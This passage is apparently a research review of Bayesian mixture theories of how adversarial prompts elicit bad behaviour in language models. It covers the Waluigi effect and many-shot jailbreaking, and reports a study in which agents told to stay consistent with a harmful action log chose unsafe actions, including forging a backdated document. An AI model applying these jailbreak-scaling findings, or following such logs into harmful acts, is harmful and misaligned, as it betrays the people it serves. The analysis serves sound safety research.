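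This analysis assumes a model with fixed weights whose behaviour changes only through text. In their conference slides, Wolf and colleagues suggest that steering, which changes a model's activations as it runs, might avoid the limitation. Whether real models satisfy the conditions on α, β and γ is a separate and more contested question.

### Protective system prompts

In this framework, a system prompt that encourages good behaviour has the same authority as any other text. If it resembles text from the well-behaved component, it counts as evidence for that component.

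Let β′ be an upper limit on how much evidence a well-behaved sentence supplies, on average, in favour of P₊. A protective prompt of m sentences then lowers the ill-behaved component's log-odds by at most about β′m, and the user has to make up the loss at β per sentence. Theorem 2 in the Wolf and colleagues paper adds this to the length in Theorem 1:

(β′/β) × m + (σ/β) × √(m/δ) + 1

The middle term allows for protective prompts that happen to carry more evidence than average. The variance of the evidence is at most σ² per sentence, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. The final 1 counts a single badly behaved sentence, which the proof requires because the components may produce similar text until misbehaviour comes up.

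With the values the team estimated for one Llama model (β = 20, β′ = 30, σ² = 50) and δ = 0.1, a ten-sentence protective prompt adds about 20 sentences to the guaranteed length. The added protection grows only in proportion to the prompt's length. Real system prompts may do better, because developers can train a model to give them more weight than a user's messages. A mixture of text sources doesn't represent that training.

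### Conversations

In a conversation, the model's own replies are part of the evidence. At the start, they almost certainly come from the well-behaved component, so each one lowers the odds of the ill-behaved component. The amount of user text in Theorem 3 therefore increases with each reply, by about β′/β sentences for each sentence the model writes, plus an allowance for variation and one extra sentence per turn.

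Suppose again that α is one in a million and β is 0.5, and that each sentence of a good reply lowers the log-odds of the ill-behaved component by 0.4 nats. If the user writes three sentences per message and the model answers with two, each full exchange raises the log-odds by 1.5 − 0.8, or 0.7. The odds become even at the user's 19th message, after the user has written 57 sentences, whereas a single prompt would have needed only 28.

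If the user writes only one sentence per message, each exchange changes the log-odds by 0.5 − 0.8, or −0.3, so harmful output becomes less likely as the conversation goes on. The framework can therefore fit both a refusal rate that falls over many turns, as Salmani and Lewis measured, and one that holds or rises, as it seemed to do in Owiredu-Ashley's conversations. This makes the theory hard to test unless someone also measures how much evidence each side's messages carry.

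Past the tipping point, the replies help the user, because they now mostly come from the ill-behaved component. The April 2023 version also concludes that a model that has started to misbehave will keep doing so until the later text is about as long as the prompt that caused the misbehaviour.

On this account, an adversarial prompt should work less well when it is spread over many turns. If an escalating conversation works better than one long prompt containing the same evidence, the mixture alone can't explain why. The account's treatment of good replies is also open to dispute. According to the Waluigi argument, for example, a good reply is weak evidence of a good character, because a bad character pretending to be good would write the same thing.

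### Choosing the best of several replies

A developer can also have the model write n replies and show the user only the one that scores best for behaviour. The user sees a bad reply only if all n come from the ill-behaved component, which happens with probability w^n. With w = 0.5 and n = 10, that is about one in a thousand.

Choosing the best of n replies gives limited protection because w rises quickly once the evidence passes the tipping point. By Theorem 4, this method adds only (log n)/β sentences to the guaranteed prompt length. With a hundred replies and β at 0.5, that is about nine more sentences for a hundred times as much computation. The calculation also assumes a scorer that never mistakes a bad reply for a good one.

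### Experiments on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a model with 13 billion weights that Meta released in 2023. They studied two behaviours, agreeableness and hostility to immigration, using statements on both sides from a published test collection. The results therefore concern opinions and manners in a model of that generation, not dangerous requests.

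Nobody can separate a trained model into its well-behaved and ill-behaved components, if it has them, so the team used two models as stand-ins. The original chat model represented P₊, and a copy trained further on several hundred badly behaved statements represented P₋. They had the ill-behaved copy write prompts of increasing length, and after each one they measured the KL divergence between the two models' continuations. For agreeableness, the divergence never fell below about 20 nats as the prompts grew, so they took 20 as an estimate of β. They took β′ = 30 from the top of the same curve, although Theorems 2 and 3 require the divergence in the opposite direction, measured on well-behaved text.

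With a β of 20, one sentence multiplies the odds by about 485 million, so a component with a prior of one in a trillion would reach even odds in less than two sentences. The stand-in probably exaggerates the gap between the components, because a model trained on a few hundred similar statements will differ from the original in style and subject as well as behavior, and the KL divergence includes all of these differences. A natural ill-behaved component, made up of varied text from the training data, might be much harder to distinguish from the well-behaved one.

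A second experiment tested the main prediction, that the chat model turns into its ill-behaved component as its prompt includes more of that component's text. If so, the KL divergence between P₋ and the whole model should start near log(1/α), fall by about β with each sentence, and reach zero after roughly log(1/α)/β sentences. The divergence between an ill-behaved copy of Llama 2 and the original fell towards zero. A straight line fitted to the first three sentences gave a ratio log(1/α)/β of about 3.

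The team then checked whether behaviour changed at the same point. They gave the model ten prompts, sampled 32 replies after each sentence of each prompt, and classified each reply by hand based on its first sentence. After one sentence, every reply was still good. The share of good replies then fell at about the predicted three sentences. Adding a default protective prompt delayed the fall by about one sentence. The agreement between the two measurements gives some support to the theory, since the model's probabilities could have changed without affecting its behaviour.

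This support is weaker than it looks because the two experiments formatted their text differently. According to the appendix, Wolf and colleagues chose a format for the first experiment in which the chat model kept resisting, so that it could represent P₊. For the second, they chose a format that made it give in. The same kind of bad statements therefore changed the model's behaviour in only one of the formats. The theory didn't predict which format that would be, although a Bayesian can say that the two carried different amounts of evidence.

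Across both behaviours, the paper gives possible values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. The first range puts α between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 11 trillion, which is best read as the starting height of a fitted curve rather than the literal chance that Llama 2 would misbehave unprompted.

The team also looked for signs of the two components inside Llama models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. A simple classifier could tell good statements from bad ones using the models' activations for the last word of each statement, with about 95% accuracy averaged over 100 behaviours. The models evidently represent the difference, as they must if the theory is right. But this doesn't establish a mixture, because a model with one consistent character would also need to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it.

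### Does safety training make bad behaviour easier to tell apart?

The prompt length needed depends on log(1/α) divided by β, so training that lowers α could still make a model easier to push into misbehaving if it raised β enough. Suppose a behaviour starts with a prior of 1 in 100 and a β of 0.5, so a prompt needs about 9 sentences to bring it to even odds. If training cuts the prior to one in a million but raises β to 2.5, the prompt needs only between 5 and 6 sentences.

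In April 2023, Wolf and colleagues conjectured that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training that rewards replies people prefer, has this side effect. They reasoned that RLHF makes a model better at separating good sentences from bad ones, which increases the divergence between the components. They suggested that this might explain earlier findings that some undesired behaviours became more common with more RLHF.

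The later versions of the paper include a first test, which repeats the second experiment on the Llama 2 13B model as it was before post-training. The fitted β was only 1 to 2 nats per sentence, about a fifth of the chat version's value. The sign was the same for both behaviours. But the comparison covers only one pair of models, and β here is just the slope of the falling curve. A chat model starts further from ill-behaved text, so if both models adapt to a prompt within a few sentences for some other reason, the chat model's curve will still be steeper.

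The pre-trained model was also easier to provoke. It produced bad replies after a single sentence, while the chat model's replies were still all good. Any effect RLHF had on β in this case didn't cancel the benefit of a smaller α.

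## What the Bayesian result assumes, and what happens when the assumptions change

Wolf and colleagues proved that some prompt can bring out a model's ill-behaved component however small its prior weight α is, because each sentence of bad text multiplies the component's odds. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities for whole texts form a mixture. It also assumes that α is above zero, and that the ill-behaved component keeps behaving badly whatever text comes first and stays statistically distinguishable from the well-behaved component. Changing some of these assumptions gives very different predictions.

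### A withdrawn counterexample

Some of the most useful criticism of the theorem comes from online discussions in 2023. For example, a commenter on *LLMs sometimes generate purely negatively reinforced text*, a forum post by the researcher Fabien Roger about a different problem, said that Theorem 1 looked false and linked to an attempted counterexample.

The model in the counterexample can write only three sentences, A, B and C. C is bad and scores −1, while A and B score +1. With no prompt, the model writes A 80% of the time and C 20% of the time. After any prompt, it still writes A 80% of the time but writes B instead of C the other 20%. Any prompt therefore raises the model's expected score from 0.6 to 1.

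The critic split the model into a component with weight 0.8 that always writes A and a component with weight 0.2 that writes everything else. The two never write the same sentence, so the KL divergence between them is infinite, and the smaller component scores −1 when there is no prompt. The result's conditions seem to hold, but no prompt brings the model close to −1.

Another reader replied that the critic had misread a definition. The definition requires the ill-behaved component's *highest* expected score across all prompts to be γ or lower, but the critic had taken it to mean the lowest. In the counterexample, the smaller component writes B after every prompt and scores +1, so it fails the condition. The critic accepted this and marked the counterexample as wrong. The exchange concerned an early version of the paper. Wolf and colleagues have since revised and renumbered their definitions,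 but the current definition still uses the highest score and also excludes the counterexample.

Apart from the misreading, the counterexample also fails because its model is not a mixture over whole texts. If it were, a prompt consisting of the sentence C could only have come from the smaller component, so that component's weight would rise to 1 and the model would always write B. Instead it still writes A 80% of the time, so its weights never change. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues stress that the mixture assumption applies to the whole accumulated text, not to the reply alone.

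After withdrawing the counterexample, the critic still thought the theorem taught little, because it's unsurprising that a user can make bad behaviour probable if it is always possible and the user can always supply more evidence for it. In a reply under *LLMs sometimes generate purely negatively reinforced text*, a commenter, apparently Roger himself, made nearly the same complaint. He called the paper "mostly misleading" for assuming a model that is 99% certain to be friendly and 1% certain to be malicious, with the two distinguishable over a long enough prompt. The 1% is only an example, since the theorem covers any α above zero. The commenter also suspected that the paper had left out the assumption that the bad behaviour remains possible after an arbitrarily long prompt, but that assumption is the condition the critic had misread.

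The complaint is fair about the existence of a bad prompt. But the theorem also gives a rate, and few people would guess from the premises alone that making a behaviour a million times rarer adds only 28 sentences to the prompt in the earlier example. The bigger problem was how the paper presented the result. In an early abstract, Wolf and colleagues claimed that prompts can trigger any behaviour that has a finite probability of appearing. In the abstract of the ICML version, they added a substantial restriction, "within the limits of this framework".

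### A model that ignores its prompt

Another participant in the discussion argued that the result depends mostly on the mixture assumption, giving the example of a model that ignores its prompt. Suppose the model writes each sentence independently, and each has a 1% chance of being bad. Bad output is always possible, and good and bad sentences may be easy to tell apart. But the chance of a bad sentence stays at 1% whether the prompt is empty or contains ten thousand insults. A user could still get a bad sentence by trying repeatedly, but no prompt would make one more likely on a single attempt.

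The theorem doesn't apply because this model has no persistently bad component, however one divides it up. If a component with weight α always wrote bad sentences, the probability of n bad sentences in a row would be at least α for every n, but in this model it is 0.01^n. Ten in a row has a probability of 10^−20, so α can't be larger than that, and longer runs lower this bound towards zero.

A 1% chance of a bad *sentence* is therefore different from a 1% weight on a bad *character*. Chat models assign some probability to almost any sentence because of how they compute probabilities, but this doesn't show that α is above zero. Showing that would require evidence that one bad sentence makes the next more likely.

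In-context learning shows that real models don't ignore their prompts, but a model could learn to ignore some sentences, which would also break the assumption. If it ignored a random half of the evidence, a prompt would have to be about twice as long to have the same effect. If training taught it to ignore the very sentences that are evidence for the ill-behaved component, a longer prompt would make no difference.

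### The case for the mixture

Wolf and colleagues defend the mixture by pointing out that a model's training data comes from many sources, which can always be sorted into two groups. But any distribution can be split in two, even into identical halves. It is harder to find a split in which one group behaves badly after *every* prompt, and sorting sources by their average behaviour doesn't guarantee one. A forum full of abuse may also contain polite threads, and even there a polite opening makes a polite continuation more likely. The defence is also less convincing for a chat model than for a pre-trained one, because post-training rewards good replies rather than simply teaching the model to match another body of text.

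The mixture is attractive because it explains why a model's behaviour depends so strongly on context. Wolf and colleagues describe their two components as one analysable choice and leave more realistic assumptions to future work. The participant who proposed the prompt-ignoring model also read the paper fairly generously, as formalising an argument that people had already been making informally about the Waluigi effect. This is the idea that training a model to play a good character also makes the opposite character easier to bring out. Anyone who believes that models do this sort of inference has to accept the result.

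### Distinguishability affects the length of the prompt

The appendix defends distinguishability by pointing to its role in the proof, where a steady supply of at least β nats per sentence keeps the required prompt short. A footnote adds that the divergence between the two components can shrink towards zero as a power of the prompt's length. The speed at which it shrinks makes an enormous difference to how the weights change. Suppose the prior is 1 in 1,000 and the first sentence supplies 0.5 nats:

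| Evidence from the kth sentence | Sentences needed for even odds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (constant) | 14 |
| 0.5/√k | 58 |
| 0.5/k | about 560,000 |
| 0.5/k² | never |

If the kth part of the prompt adds 0.5/k nats of evidence, the required prompt would be too long for a million-token context. If it adds 0.5/k² nats, the total evidence never exceeds about 0.82 nats, however long the prompt is.

The model still misbehaves if its components become hard to tell apart after a long stretch of bad text, provided that the other conditions hold. The "well-behaved" component then produces text much like the ill-behaved one's, so the weights on the components don't have to change much.

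In fact, some bad prompt must exist without any assumption about β. The mixture guarantees that the model gives every text at least α times the probability that the ill-behaved component gives it:

P(s) ≥ α × P₋(s)

The log likelihood ratio between P₋ and the whole model can therefore never exceed log(1/α), however long the text. Over n sentences, the KL divergence between them also adds up to at most log(1/α), so for at least one of those sentences it averages no more than log(1/α)/n. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits how far two expected scores can differ when the KL divergence is small. With scores from −1 to +1, the difference is at most √(2 × KL). To bring the model within ε of the ill-behaved component's score, it is therefore enough to consider texts of up to

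n = 2 × log(1/α) / ε²

sentences. With α at one in a million and ε at 0.1, this comes to about 2,760 sentences, compared with 35 from Theorem 1 when β is 0.5. Distinguishability makes the guaranteed prompt short, but the conclusion that a bad prompt exists needs only the mixture, a positive α and an ill-behaved component that never reforms.

### If the prior is zero

No prompt works when α = 0, but training may not remove the bad component completely, because penalising its outputs doesn't necessarily erase it.

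Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested a related possibility on Pythia-160M, a small language model. He trained it to avoid a set of random passwords, each made of 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26. He then trained it to produce most of these passwords after a special marker, while still penalising all of them elsewhere. The remaining 5% of passwords appeared only in examples that taught the model not to write them. After the marker, the model still gave the tokens of these passwords a probability of roughly 4.3% each, about 13% higher than the 3.8% expected by chance. The model had evidently stored some information about these passwords in order to avoid them, and the further training made a little of it usable.

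The effect was small, appeared only in some models, and required freezing half of the network during training. It also came from changing the weights, whereas an adversarial user can change only the text. The experiment shows that a model can retain information it encountered only as something to avoid, but it doesn't show that a prompt can recover that information.

In *LLMs sometimes generate purely negatively reinforced text*, Roger notes that when users recover harmful behaviour from a chat model, the model could usually already produce it before safety training. A positive α is the natural assumption in those cases, but it's less obvious for behaviour the model never learned.

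No finite test can show that α is exactly zero. How long a prompt can get without exposing a bad component depends heavily on β. If each sentence supplied only 0.01 nats, a prompt of 1,000 sentences would supply 10. That would bring a prior of 1 in 22,000 to even odds, but not a prior of 1 in 1,000,000.

### Characters that change partway through a text

In the basic mixture, one component is chosen before the first sentence and generates the whole text. But in real texts, a villain may reform or an angry commenter may calm down. A hidden Markov model, a standard model of sequences produced by a changing hidden state, allows for such changes. The person who proposed the prompt-ignoring model also gave the hidden Markov model as an example where the theorem fails, because a component that can return to good behaviour no longer behaves badly after every prompt.

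Suppose, for illustration, that after each sentence the bad state has a 20% chance of turning good, and that good states never turn bad. Let p be the probability that the latest sentence came from the bad state, given the text up to and including that sentence. The chance that the next sentence comes from the bad state is then 0.8 × p. Even if a prompt makes p equal to 1, this chance is only 0.8.

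Weaker evidence leads to a lower plateau. If each sentence adds 0.5 nats of evidence, multiplying the odds of the bad state by e^0.5 as in the earlier examples, the chance of the bad state settles at about 49%. Below 0.22 nats per sentence, the chance doesn't build up, because the state's tendency to return to good outweighs the evidence.

Theorem 1 guarantees that an adversarial prompt can bring the score arbitrarily close to the ill-behaved component's own. With the earlier scores of −0.8 for the bad state and +0.9 for the good one, the lowest score a prompt can reach here is −0.46, so the guarantee fails, although a user who gets a bad sentence four times out of five will hardly notice. Longer harmful answers are harder to get. Starting from the 80% ceiling, the chance that ten sentences in a row all come from the bad state is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The theorem doesn't cover this case because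 it concerns only the next sentence. Wolf and colleagues say that extending it to longer outputs would mean scoring larger blocks of text, with different values of α and β.

Switching from good states to bad ones weakens the protection that α = 0 provides. If a good state has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning bad after each sentence, then a model that certainly starts in a good state has a 0.1% chance of being in a bad one after one sentence, and a prompt can raise that chance. If bad states never turned good, neutral text alone would raise the chance to one half after about 690 sentences. Behaviour would then drift in long conversations even if the user had no hostile aim.

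### Evidence that fades

A model may also give less weight to text far back in its context. Filbry and colleagues cite earlier work in which models weighed evidence by its position, and Anthropic warns that recall falls as the context grows.

Suppose each new sentence reduces the weight of all earlier evidence by 10%. If every sentence supplies 0.5 nats when new, the total is

0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 nats

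An endless prompt then provides no more evidence than ten sentences at full strength, or five nats in total. That multiplies the odds by about 148, which raises a prior of 1 in 1,000 to only about 13%. To reach even odds, the user needs stronger evidence in each sentence, at least 0.69 nats in this example, because extra length can't make up for a shortfall. A lower prior now provides lasting protection. With a prior of one in a million, the same endless prompt would raise the probability to only 0.015%, whereas in the basic mixture the lower prior only doubles the length needed.

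This result depends on the prior keeping its full strength while the evidence fades. That seems reasonable if the prior comes from the model's weights. But a protective system prompt is part of the context, usually far from the latest message, so its influence could fade too. If the entire log-odds, including the prior, shrink by 10% at each sentence, they settle at +5 whatever the prior was, which corresponds to a 99.3% chance of bad behaviour. The odds become even after nine sentences, compared with 14 when nothing fades. Forgetting can therefore make a model much safer or much easier to corrupt, depending on whether the prior fades along with the evidence.

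### Telling the structures apart

All these structures agree about very short prompts, where a behaviour with a low prior stays rare. They soon separate. Here is the predicted chance that the next sentence comes from the bad component or state, starting from 1 in 1,000 and adding 0.5 nats of evidence per sentence:

| Structure | 10 sentences | 20 sentences | 50 sentences | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
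| Fixed mixture | 13% | 96% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Bad state returns to good (20%) | 1.5% | 17% | 49% | 49% |
| Evidence fades (10%) | 2.5% | 7.5% | 13% | 13% |
| Evidence and prior both fade (10%) | 70% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Model ignores its prompt | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The prediction that more bad text makes bad behaviour more likely holds in every row except the last. The stronger prediction, that a long enough prompt makes it almost certain however low the prior, holds only if the bad character persists and the prior's influence doesn't last longer than the evidence's.

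A plateau below 100% would count against the fixed mixture, but it wouldn't show whether the cause was switching or fading. Using sentences that each carry stronger evidence would help to separate the two. At 2 nats per sentence, fading evidence still adds up to 20 nats, enough to make bad behaviour almost certain. The switching model levels off at about 77%, and it never passes 80% however strong the evidence is.

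Adding neutral text is another way to tell the models apart. Placing a neutral sentence between every two bad ones changes nothing in the fixed mixture, but it lowers the plateau from 13% to about 1.4% when only the evidence fades, and from 49% to about 11% in the switching model. Reordering the same sentences would also matter in these two models, but not in a fixed mixture whose sentences are independent pieces of evidence.

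Existing refusal curves can't show whether the model is a fixed mixture or has a state that can return to good. In the conversations that Salmani and Lewis followed, between 15% and 44% of replies were still safe at the 51st reply, which looks more like a plateau than a complete shift to bad replies. But a fixed mixture could produce the same average if most, but not all, conversations had passed their tipping point, especially since the simulated user's messages differed between conversations. A better test would freeze a single long history and sample the next reply many times. Well past the tipping point, nearly all of those replies should be bad under a fixed mixture, but a mix of good and bad if the state can return to good.

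## Whether a model's own replies make later replies worse

In a mixture model, each of the model's own replies is evidence about which component is producing the text. If those replies tended to favour the ill-behaved component, the model could start behaving badly in a long conversation without any pressure from the user. Nardo (2023) argued in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that this happens, because a bad character can pretend to be good but a good character doesn't act badly, so only the bad character can reveal itself through its replies.

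### The Waluigi argument

Luigi is a hero of Nintendo's Mario games, and Waluigi is his spiteful counterpart. Nardo uses "luigi" for the well-behaved character that developers want and "waluigi" for a character with the opposite traits that could say the same words while concealing those traits. The post treats a language model as a weighted set of simulated characters. This is the mixture that Wolf and colleagues describe, but with many components instead of two.

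Nardo's example is a chatbot whose prompt shows it agreeing that croissants are terrible. Someone who hates croissants would say that, but so would someone who secretly loves them and lives under a regime that bans them. After such a prompt, the model still assigns some probability to both characters.

Nardo also gives three reasons to expect the Waluigi effect proper, the claim that training in one trait makes its opposite easier to elicit. Rules tend to appear where people break them, so a forum banner forbidding a topic suggests that users keep raising it. Once a text has described a character's traits in detail, specifying the opposite character takes little extra information. Stories that introduce a hero also tend to include a villain with the opposite traits. One commenter found the evidence for the effect weak, since fine-tuning seemed to have made ChatGPT harder to provoke. In Wolf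 and colleagues' comparison, the chat version of Llama 2 likewise resisted longer than the pre-trained version.

For long conversations, the more important claim is that the model will eventually turn into the waluigi and stay that way. A later forum post, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, treats this as a separate claim and names it the Waluigi Collapse Conjecture. Nardo argues that at every step there is some chance that the text takes a turn only a waluigi would take, and the luigi's weight then drops to almost nothing. No polite sentence can do the same to the waluigi, because a waluigi pretending to be a luigi would have written it too. The waluigi is therefore an end state, or "attractor".

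Nardo's evidence was a set of conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, turned rude and never became polite again. People had collected these conversations because the chatbot behaved badly in them, so they are weak evidence of how often it turned rude. Another commenter pointed out that fiction has plenty of gruff characters who turn out to be kind, so even a rude sentence doesn't rule out a luigi.

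### For an ideal predictor, the expected weight never changes

The argument notices that evidence for the waluigi can arrive in one large jump, but it neglects how unlikely the jump is. Suppose the ill-behaved component has weight w after the text so far, and let P₋(x) and P₊(x) be the two components' probabilities for the next sentence x. A model that samples from its own predictions writes x with probability

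P(x) = w × P₋(x) + (1 − w) × P₊(x)

By Bayes' rule, the weight after x is w × P₋(x) / P(x). The expected new weight is the average of this over all possible sentences, each counted by its probability:

sum over x of P(x) × [w × P₋(x) / P(x)] = w × sum over x of P₋(x) = w

The P(x) terms cancel, and the ill-behaved component's probabilities add up to 1, so the expected weight after the next sentence equals the present weight. Repeating this step shows that the expected weight after any number of sentences also equals the present weight. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

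Take the earlier example in which half of the ill-behaved component's sentences are insults, against one in ten of the well-behaved component's, and start with w at 1%. The model writes an insult 10.4% of the time, which raises w to 4.8%. The other 89.6% of the time it writes a civil sentence, which lowers w to 0.56%. The average is still exactly 1%. (The log-odds do fall on average, which is why good replies usually work against the user in Wolf and colleagues' analysis of conversations.)

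This limits how often a model's own replies can lead it into bad behaviour. Let q be the chance that w ever climbs from 1% to at least 50%. If the conversation ends as soon as that happens, the expected value of w at the end is still 1%. Conversations that reached 50% contribute at least 0.5 × q to that expected value, and the others can't contribute less than zero, so q is at most 2%. The same reasoning gives a limit of 1.1% for a climb to 90%. Both limits hold however long the conversation runs and however deceptive the bad character is.

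A commenter on Nardo's post imagined two sources of text, one that tosses a fair coin to write 0 or 1 and one that writes only zeros. A single 1 proves that the coin is producing the text, while a zero only halves the coin's odds, which is the asymmetry Nardo describes. But if the two sources start with equal weight, the chance of an endless run of zeros is 50%, just as if one source had been picked at the start and used throughout. Each zero makes a 1 less likely at the next step, and those shrinking chances never add up to certainty. If the coin starts with a weight of 1%, the chance of ever seeing a 1 is also 1%.

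Within a conversation, a model's own replies do affect its later ones. In the coin example with a 1% start, the chance that the first digit is a 1 is 0.5%, but after one 1, the chance that the next digit is a 1 is 50%. Bad replies therefore cluster, as unsafe replies did in *TAF-MED*, while the average failure rate across conversations stays the same from turn to turn. Clustering alone doesn't show that models get worse as conversations get longer.

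The user's messages are not sampled from the model's predictions, so an adversarial user can keep raising the weight on the ill-behaved component. If the characters are fixed, a drift towards that component requires either a user who supplies evidence for it or a model that departs from ideal updating.

### How much weight a pretender could start with

Nardo accepted that the commenters might be right about the mathematics, but suggested that training had already removed the waluigis that reveal themselves at random. The remaining ones would be deceptive from the start, and each would reveal itself only in response to a particular phrase.

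This argument has some force, because the 2% bound depends on the starting weight being 1%. Suppose a pretender had a weight of 70% and behaved perfectly for its first ten replies. The model would pass any short test and then misbehave in 70% of conversations, without any change in the expected weight. A low failure rate at the first reply therefore doesn't show that the starting weight is low if the bad character behaves well at first. However, if something the user writes triggers the misbehavior, the user is again supplying the evidence.

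Nardo argued that pretenders would have a lot of weight because RLHF can't remove them. Raters like a pretender's replies as much as a sincere character's, so training keeps both characters. A commenter replied that this doesn't show that RLHF makes matters worse. To do that, training would have to strengthen the pretender relative to the sincere character, and a pretender that never wrote anything different during training couldn't earn a different reward. Someone else objected to describing training as killing off members of a population, since it adjusts a single model in small steps.

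The objections seem right. Identical replies receive identical rewards, so the argument shows at most that RLHF leaves the ratio of pretender to sincere character unchanged. Nobody in the discussion had measured that ratio.

### Limited memory and changing characters

Other commenters thought Nardo's conclusion could still hold because a language model has limited memory. Suppose the luigi and the waluigi start out equally likely, and the waluigi writes a bad sentence half of the time until its first one, then always misbehaves. If the model can read only the last ten sentences, ten good ones lower the waluigi's probability to 1 in 1,025. It can't fall further because older sentences drop out of memory, so each later sentence has a 1 in 2,050 chance of being bad until one is. That sentence rules out the luigi permanently, because the model will always have a bad sentence in view from then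 on. The model therefore switches to the waluigi after about 2,050 sentences on average and never switches back. With unlimited memory, half of all conversations would never switch.

*Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Nardo's follow-up of March 2023, describes a toy model of this kind in which the text ends up entirely unfriendly whatever the starting point. Nardo also concedes that waluigis are not the only end states, and that a model left to write indefinitely is more likely to get stuck repeating a phrase.

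Lengthening the window from ten sentences to 30 raises the average wait in the example to about two billion sentences. A pretender that slips only once in a hundred sentences is harder to rule out. After a hundred good sentences, it still has a weight of 27%, and it would slip after roughly 370 more. Forgetting therefore matters mainly when a bad character can fill most of the window without slipping, which is hard in models that accept a million tokens.

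A character that changes partway through the text is a better candidate explanation for drift. The constant-expectation result applies to a fixed hidden variable, such as which component is writing the whole text, and doesn't cover a state that can switch. One commenter observed that in fiction a good character is more likely to turn out to be a villain than a villain is to turn out to be good. A model that has learned such plots could drift towards bad behaviour while still following Bayes' rule. However, stories of redemption are also common. Another participant expected the problem to fade if developers trained models on dialogues in which an assistant makes a small slip and then corrects it, because the model would learn that assistants don't behave like characters in novels.

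### Whether real models keep their expectations constant

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether models' average predictions change as they read their own output, though not with harmful requests. They had the models continue simple random sequences. The averages held steady over short continuations but drifted over longer ones, and the researchers concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. They tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are all old models now.

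Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found nearly the opposite pattern on a more ordinary task. Llama-3.1-8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with each answer added to the context. Its average probabilities for the options shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of this early drift disappeared when the prompt already contained five answers the model had given independently. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a steady average is necessary for ideal updating but doesn't prove it.

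So a model's own output can change its later output in a way that the ideal predictor's output cannot. Neither study suggests that this change makes harmful replies more likely, and in the second study it lasted only a few answers.

Entrenchment would be a more worrying departure. *Martingale Score* (2025) defines it as a systematic tendency to update towards what one already leans to, regardless of the evidence. An entrenched model could turn a slight early lean towards compliance into a strong one on its own. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested for entrenchment in a search problem, using another model to estimate beliefs from the written reasoning, and ruled it out. Beliefs changed most when the first data arrived, and those data largely replaced the prior. But the data came from outside the model, so the result doesn't show how a model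 responds to its own earlier replies.

### Harmful actions in an agent's log

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested that more directly with agents, models that carry out a task by choosing one action after another while reading a log of their past actions. Its 100 hand-written scenarios covered ten areas, including finance, healthcare and academic integrity. In each, the log held three harmful actions, and the model had to choose the next one from two safe and two unsafe options. In one scenario, the agent has asked for leaked exam material, paid for it and used it to plan its studying. It can now tell the instructor, hand the material over for a ruling, keep using it quietly or share answers with friends.

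Seventeen models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Qwen faced every scenario under two sets of instructions. One set was neutral. The other added a sentence requiring the agent to stay consistent with the strategy in its history. These are the shares of unsafe choices for eight of the models:

| Model | Neutral instructions | Told to stay consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
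| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |

As a control for the second column, Rodríguez Salgado reordered the options in three ways for five of the models, and their rates of unsafe choices under the consistency instruction moved by at most seven percentage points. In a second control, the log held three safe actions instead, and the same instruction produced unsafe choices no more than 8% of the time in any model. Mixed logs gave intermediate results that varied widely. A single harmful action after two safe ones raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate from 4% to 100% and Sonnet 4.6's to 44%, while GPT-5.5's stayed at 3% or below until the log held two harmful actions, when it reached 76%.

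The exact rates are uncertain. Each comes from one attempt per scenario, with step-by-step reasoning switched off where the provider allowed it, and Rodríguez Salgado alone wrote the logs and scored the options. In the experiment that varied the log, Opus 4.7 made unsafe choices about 70% of the time after three harmful actions, compared with 91% in the main test.

Rodríguez Salgado argues that safety training concentrates on the current request, while the model treats the log as a demonstration of how this agent acts. Stronger models follow demonstrations better, which would explain why Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano changed so little. But the strongest Claude and GPT models never followed the same demonstration under neutral instructions, so their result mostly reflects obedience to the instruction. They also had to infer the strategy from the log, because the instruction names no harmful act.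 The models were probably not just copying, because the options were new and many models went further than the earlier conduct. In a scenario about a student who had discarded inconvenient survey data, nine of the thirteen models that chose an unsafe action picked the worst one, forging a backdated document to justify the exclusions.

The log may have had a larger effect on its own in the Gemini and DeepSeek models, which often chose unsafe actions under neutral instructions. No test combined neutral instructions with a safe log, so this is uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate also fell from 76% to 47% when the options were reordered, so part of the 76% came from their order.

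These rates don't conflict with the constant-expectation result, because a researcher wrote the harmful actions instead of sampling them from the models. The zero rates under neutral instructions don't refute the Bayesian account either, because three actions may be too little evidence to overcome a low prior. A few examples were too little in the tests by Bigelow and colleagues.

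## What many-example prompts show about the rate of change

Many-example prompts offer the easiest way to measure how quickly behaviour changes, because researchers can add a few examples at a time and test the model after each step. Anil and colleagues reported in 2024 that the negative log-probability of a harmful reply, which is lower when the model is more likely to produce that reply, falls as a power of the number of such replies already in the prompt. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

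### Surprise, intercept and slope

Surprise here means negative log-likelihood (NLL), or −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to a particular reply. The NLL is 4.6 for a reply with a probability of 1%, 0.69 at 50%, and zero at 100%. It can change noticeably long before the model's behaviour does. For example, the NLL of a harmful reply halves when its probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, even though the model still refuses almost every time.

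A power law for n examples has the form

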